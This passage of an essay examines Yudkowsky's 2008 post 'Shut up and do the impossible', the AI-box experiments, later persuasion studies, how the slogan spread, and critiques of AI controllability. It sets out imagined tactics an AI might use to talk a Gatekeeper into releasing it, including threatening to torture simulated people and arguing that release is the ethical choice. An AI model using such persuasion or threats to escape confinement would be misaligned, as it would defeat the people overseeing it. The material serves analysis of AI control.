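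These results strengthen the weakest part of the believers' case. In 2002, the idea that an AI could persuade better than a skilled human was speculation. Experiments have now shown it in text conversations between strangers. The games may even have understated the danger in one respect, because Yudkowsky could only type at human speed. But the AI did no better than the debaters once it had to write as they did, so the experiments provide no evidence that greater intelligence alone makes a persuader irresistible.

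They also measured something easier to achieve than a release. A group's average rating can move by 14 points because many people shifted a little, whereas a Gatekeeper has to make a definite decision to let the AI out. The participants had not resolved in advance to hold their position, had no duty to defend it, and lost nothing by changing their minds. A Gatekeeper knows exactly what the other side wants and has promised not to give it. The closest result to a release is that 48% of those who first opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI. But human persuaders achieved the same with 24% to 34% of opponents, which suggests that many of these opinions were not firm to begin with. The donations were real but tiny, and no participant had promised beforehand not to give.

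When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no remaining effect on a new decision about donating. This fading offers little reassurance about boxing, because a guard needs to be persuaded only long enough to release the AI.

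### What a better test would need

A convincing test of the original question would use Gatekeepers with no loyalty to either side of the argument, recruited by someone other than the AI party. The recruiter should record how firmly each Gatekeeper intends to refuse, which could be done through the public questioning that Finney proposed. Some Gatekeepers should also talk with a player who makes no attempt to get out, to show how many would release the AI unprompted.

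The organisers would have to register the number of games, the rules and the stakes before the first game, and then publish every result. Announcing each game separately, as Yudkowsky recommended, guards against hiding that game's result but not against ending the series when the results look favourable. The organisers would also need to run many games, because even with ideal Gatekeepers, three wins in five are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 60 wins in 100 games, the range would shrink to roughly 50% to 70%.

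Stakes are harder to design. In a July 2002 reply on SL4, Anders Sandberg suggested a role-playing scenario that would give the Gatekeeper more motivation to keep the AI in. Betting money would give the Gatekeeper a real motive, but a Gatekeeper who can lose money only by releasing the AI has a reason to stop considering whether to release it. It would be fairer to decide in advance, without telling the Gatekeeper, whether the AI in the story is safe, and to penalise both releasing a dangerous AI and confining a safe one.

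The conversations may not need to be published in full. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly to protect personal data, but released 24 examples, their code and the data behind their results. Independent reviewers could read the box-game transcripts in confidence and report whether each gatekeeper who let the AI out did so voluntarily and within the rules. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve Yudkowsky's rule that frees the AI party from the usual limits on persuasion, so a proper test would probably be gentler than the original.

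Arenamontanus wanted someone to run such a test and publish it so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. Arenamontanus thought the obstacle was that many people interested in AI ethics had already convinced themselves and believed their time was better spent on other problems.

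## How the phrase spread and how critics read it

The first link to *Shut up and do the impossible* appeared the day after Yudkowsky published it, in a thread where readers were looking for partners for new box games. By April 2025, more than 120 posts and comments linked to it, about three in five from before 2014. This count only roughly measures the phrase's popularity, since some links come from critics and many people used the phrase without linking to the post.

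### Related slogans

The title was a variation on a joke that many of Yudkowsky's readers would have known. In 1989 the physicist David Mermin summed up a common attitude to quantum mechanics as "shut up and calculate", meaning that physicists should use the equations, which work, and stop asking what they imply about reality. Yudkowsky discussed this slogan in his essays on quantum mechanics in the spring of 2008. He thought it was a sensible policy for people without a good theory, but objected when they treated it as a theory.

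Yudkowsky already had his own version, "shut up and multiply", which dates from January 2008 and concerns decisions with lives at stake. Given a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, many people prefer the certainty. He multiplied 500 by 0.9 to get an expected 450 lives saved, and argued that the comfort of certainty did not justify saving 50 fewer people on average.

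"Shut up and calculate", "shut up and multiply" and "shut up and do the impossible" are all instructions to drop an objection and get on with the work. A physicist knows how to solve the equations and anyone can multiply, but there is no such procedure for doing the impossible. The third slogan is also hard to reconcile with the second, because multiplying requires a probability and Yudkowsky declined to give one for Friendly AI.

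### How readers used it

One of the first commenters on the 2008 post had believed, a little smugly, that Yudkowsky's life's mission was impossible, but wrote that the post "blew me away" and promised to use its message. Another preferred a gentler ethos, saying that Einstein never set out to do the impossible but worked every day on a problem he loved. This commenter also quoted Benjamin Franklin's rule that when two equally good players compete for a large sum, the one who loves money more will lose, because anxiety spoils their play.

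In August 2009 Yudkowsky listed the mantras that came to his mind while he worked on AI that summer with a colleague called Marcello. He linked to the 2008 post, though its title is not among the mantras. One of them, "Run right up the mountain!", uses the same image as the post, which described a blank wall stretching up out of reach. He now pictured Friendly AI as a huge, blank wall that he had to run up as quickly as possible. Some of the other mantras supply a little of the method that readers found missing from the post. He told himself to understand the problem before trying to solve it, and to load it into memory before going to sleep. When he caught himself worrying about the people who had already failed, he reminded himself that the worry would be wasted motion once he had solved the problem. That is probably the most practical meaning of "shut up", but the reasoning assumes success,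 and someone who never solves the problem might have benefited from asking why others had failed.

Other people used the phrase as praise. *Shutting up and doing the impossible*, a LessWrong post from September 2012, is about Leslie Gordon and Scott Berns, two physicians whose son was diagnosed with progeria at age two. Progeria is a very rare disease that resembles rapid ageing, and doctors then knew almost nothing about it. The post credits the couple with finding the genetic cause and adapting a drug to treat many of the fatal symptoms, though it acknowledges that they had help and luck. A commenter pointed out that the drug trial had only 25 participants, about a quarter of all known patients, and that its design could not rule out a placebo effect. The treatment has held up better than the comment suggested it might, and American regulators approved the drug, lonafarnib, in 2020.

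Under the same post, someone asked how often people try to do the impossible and fail, and wanted examples of that too. Another reader offered the many amateurs who had tried to square the circle. They are a poor comparison, because mathematicians have proved that construction impossible. People who spent years on an open problem and got nowhere would be a fairer sample, but few people write inspiring posts about them. People use the phrase as praise only for those who succeeded, so a collection of such stories is little evidence of whether the advice is good.

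Between 2021 and 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific blogger in the same community, linked to the post in columns on Covid-19, charitable grants and AI. By then it was a stock reference that writers could use on almost any subject.

The post continued to reach readers through group rereadings and reprints. LessWrong members reread Yudkowsky's old essays together, and *[SEQ RERUN] Shut up and do the impossible!* opened the discussion of this one in September 2012. It began with a one-line summary from the LessWrong wiki, which describes the highest level of attack as the point where "you simply shut up and solve the impossible problem". The summary added the word "simply" and left out both the painful tension Yudkowsky had described between two views and his warning that readers could lose. In 2015 MIRI collected the essays, known as the Sequences, in the e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*,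 where this one appears in a part called "Challenging the Difficult". A LessWrong reading group reached that part in April 2016. A free website, Read the Sequences, also reprints the post.

### The legend of the box games

The games gained a reputation, which Yudkowsky helped spread. In the 2008 post he quoted reactions from the forums of Something Awful, a comedy website. One poster could not see how any Gatekeeper lost, since they could type "No" every few minutes while reading other pages. Another called Yudkowsky "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to". A third was reminded of the Second Foundation, the secret society in Isaac Asimov's novels whose members control minds. Yudkowsky wrote that such moments kept him going.

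In 2009 LessWrong members compiled "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts", modelled on the internet jokes about the actor Chuck Norris. In one of the LessWrong jokes, Yudkowsky talks his way out of the womb. The AI-box games reached a far larger audience in November 2014, when Randall Munroe made them the subject of a strip in his web comic xkcd. In the strip, a man opens the box out of curiosity, and the AI, which liked being inside, forces him to put it back.

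Secrecy contributed to all this because nobody outside the games could rule out any explanation. Readers who tried to guess Yudkowsky's method tended to imagine something sinister. One commenter on the 2008 post said the only argument he could think of that would have worked on him was a threat to simulate a crowd of people and torture them until the Gatekeeper gave in. Another suggested that Yudkowsky had stepped out of the role-play and argued that a publicised win for the Gatekeeper would make people overconfident about boxing, so the ethical thing to do was to release the AI and never say why.

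A reader objected to the second guess, arguing that anyone who believed it should not have posted it, since a Gatekeeper who had already met the argument would find it easier to resist. The commenter who had posted it replied that it would persuade only people who already thought boxing hopeless, so publishing it did little harm. Yudkowsky had asked only the two players to keep quiet, but readers were now debating whether they had a duty to keep their own guesses private.

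### Unsolved or unsolvable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, used Yudkowsky's youthful complaints in a way Yudkowsky had not intended. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The paper opens with a page of epigraphs. One repeats two of the complaints that Yudkowsky quotes in the 2008 post as whining, and credits them to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky", with no sign other than the word "young" that Yudkowsky changed his mind.

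The paper's introduction is fairer to Yudkowsky. Yampolskiy quotes his distinction between "impossible" meaning mathematically proven from stated axioms and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do that", and agrees that people should study a problem closely before giving up on it. He then turns to the first meaning, which Yudkowsky had set aside. Computer scientists normally check that a problem doesn't belong to a class known to be unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. He concludes that it is unsolvable and that AI can be made safer but never completely safe, which he considers insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake.

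Much of Yampolskiy's argument depends on the standard he sets. He analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that programmers can fully verify a program as simple as one that plays tic-tac-toe. Impossibility results in computer science typically show that no single method works for every program, which doesn't rule out engineers designing one particular system that they can verify.

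Yudkowsky also asks for much less than complete safety. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he says he would accept a powerful AI that performs one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A proof that perfect safety is unattainable would not rule out meeting this lower standard. Yampolskiy's standard makes more sense over long periods, because small risks add up. A system with a 1% chance of catastrophic failure each year has about a 63% chance of failing within a century.

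In June 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research programmes, contrasted Yudkowsky's optimism in 2008 with his despair in 2022 and asked again whether the problem had stayed unsolved because it was unsolvable. Ellen's argument comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and relies on a process like natural selection. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making computer chips takes extreme heat, for example, and finished chips run best in the cold. Once machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, their parts will vary, and the variants that make their surroundings better for machines will spread, even if no machine intends it. Built-in safeguards would have to catch every such effect indefinitely to keep the Earth habitable, and Ellen thinks they can't, however friendly the first machines are.

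A commenter found this scenario plausible but did not think it proved impossibility. People often resist strong incentives, and societies can do so for generations. India's Hindu majority, for instance, could eat its cattle but has never accepted the practice. Ellen replied that machines independent of people would face none of the pressures that restrain humans, and that even if the problem were unsolvable only in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict corporate AI development. The commenter was right about the logic, because a selection pressure is a tendency, and whether safeguards could hold it back is an engineering question. Ellen's second answer is more persuasive, but in making it Ellen gives up the claim that distinguished Ellen's position from Yudkowsky's.

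Yudkowsky had addressed the question a year earlier, at the start of the list that MIRI published. He writes there that none of it is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. For decades, most of them used a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid, until researchers adopted a far simpler one that works much better. Without the textbook, he believes, people will attempt alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids, and the first serious failure will kill everyone. They also have a deadline, because more groups will be able to build a dangerous AI as computers and algorithms improve.

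In 2008 Yudkowsky told people to build Friendly AI even though he called it impossible. By 2022 he was calling it possible in principle but expected everyone to die. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about how the problem looks and the second is about how much time and how many attempts people will get. The important dispute is over those limits. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a list of disagreements soon afterwards, and a reader who had privately made a similar list summarised where the two overlapped. Both thought people can learn more from non-critical failures than talk of a "first critical try" suggests. The reader also accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "alignment is hard" to "alignment is impossible to solve within our time limit".

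### Heroic responsibility

Another criticism concerns what happens when powerful people take such advice to heart. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk since the early mailing lists, directed it at "heroic responsibility", an idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Someone who accepts heroic responsibility for a problem is answerable for the outcome, even if they followed the rules or informed the authorities. Dai was criticising this wider ethos and not the 2008 post, but the two are similar in that neither accepts having tried as an excuse.

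Dai argues that the idea, or something like it, has helped produce a race among several laboratories to force superintelligence on humanity without its consent, each saying that it must do so to save the world. The idea also seems to justify Sam Altman's resistance when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss him in 2023, if he believed the board was obstructing his mission. People are biased and some have destructive values, so societies limit the damage with boards, courts and requirements of consent. Dai thinks a doctrine that lets individuals override these checks to achieve their goals weakens the checks and leaves its believers poorly placed to criticise others who override them.

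Defenders in the thread answered that the heads of the laboratories have a different motive, the desire for power. One suggested that a person moved by responsibility will turn down money and prestige that don't help with the problem, and will keep working on it after it goes out of fashion. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky has written at length about keeping to ethical rules when the stakes are high, and that any chief executive might fight a dismissal, whether or not they hold a theory of heroism. A third proposed adding a rule against actions that some notable group would consider very harmful.

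Yudkowsky's conduct in the box games somewhat supports the defenders, since he refused to use bribery to win and later stopped playing, partly for ethical reasons. But Dai was concerned with what people will predictably do with the idea. Dai thought the drive for power was too deep-seated for warnings to correct, and noted that Yudkowsky had first proposed building a Friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. Outsiders can't easily apply the defenders' test of motives, and someone who wants power can pass it for years. Nobody in the thread showed that the laboratory leaders got their motives from Yudkowsky, though, and Dai allowed that they might have reached a similar idea independently.

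### From solving the problem to stopping the race

By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope that alignment would be solved in time. In a post dated 1 April, he wrote that MIRI had not solved it, that humanity was not going to, and that people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Some readers hoped the post was an April Fools' joke, but he seriously argued the same case two months later in the list of lethalities.

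He defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds is worth one bit. Raising the chance of survival from one in three to one in two doubles the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1, and so does raising it from one in a million to two in a million. The second improvement disappears when the chances are rounded to whole percentages, which is why he joked about doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%". With this measure, people who expect to lose can still tell useful work from useless work.

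This post kept parts of the 2008 argument. Yudkowsky still told people to keep the reasons for failure in full view, and he attacked those who justified adopting a clever scheme by saying that everyone was doomed if it didn't work. He regarded this as stepping out of reality to escape an unpleasant thought, much as he had regarded the weak solutions to the box game. But he reversed his advice about what to aim for. In 2008 he warned readers not to settle for a goal they were sure to reach, whereas in 2022 he advised them not to set their hearts on survival and to focus on dignity because they could obtain it. He also said that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was closer to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard.

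In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky seems to have given up on solving alignment before the deadline and taken on the deadline itself, a political problem for which his years of technical work had given him little preparation. This is consistent with the motto, even though he now wants everyone to stop working towards the machine that poses the original problem, because a halt had seemed just as impossible to him. In 2022 he had written, in the list on MIRI's website, that people could not just decide not to build such an AI, and that restraint by the leading companies would only delay the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. The book asks governments for something close to that, which would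 also provide the time he said alignment lacked.

Yudkowsky has also become warier of presenting his attitude as something others can copy. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, pressed him to explain how he copes with the approaching end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky (2025) said he expected his methods to work for almost no one else. His short answer to journalists is that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that "it's not about me". He considers going mad in the face of the apocalypse a cliché and declines to write it into his own character.

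Gordon Seidoh Worley resolved to save the world from superintelligent AI in the summer of 2001, at 19, during online conversations with Yudkowsky about Friendly AI. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) drops the ambition of doing it alone. It seems to Worley that little time is left and that the most promising work is now in policy and politics, which Worley had long avoided. The post does not mention Yudkowsky's motto, but it rejects the idea of one person confronting a seemingly impossible problem alone. Worley still thinks people can save the world by working together, as many did to protect the ozone layer and fix the Y2K computer bug, and continues to write to elected representatives.
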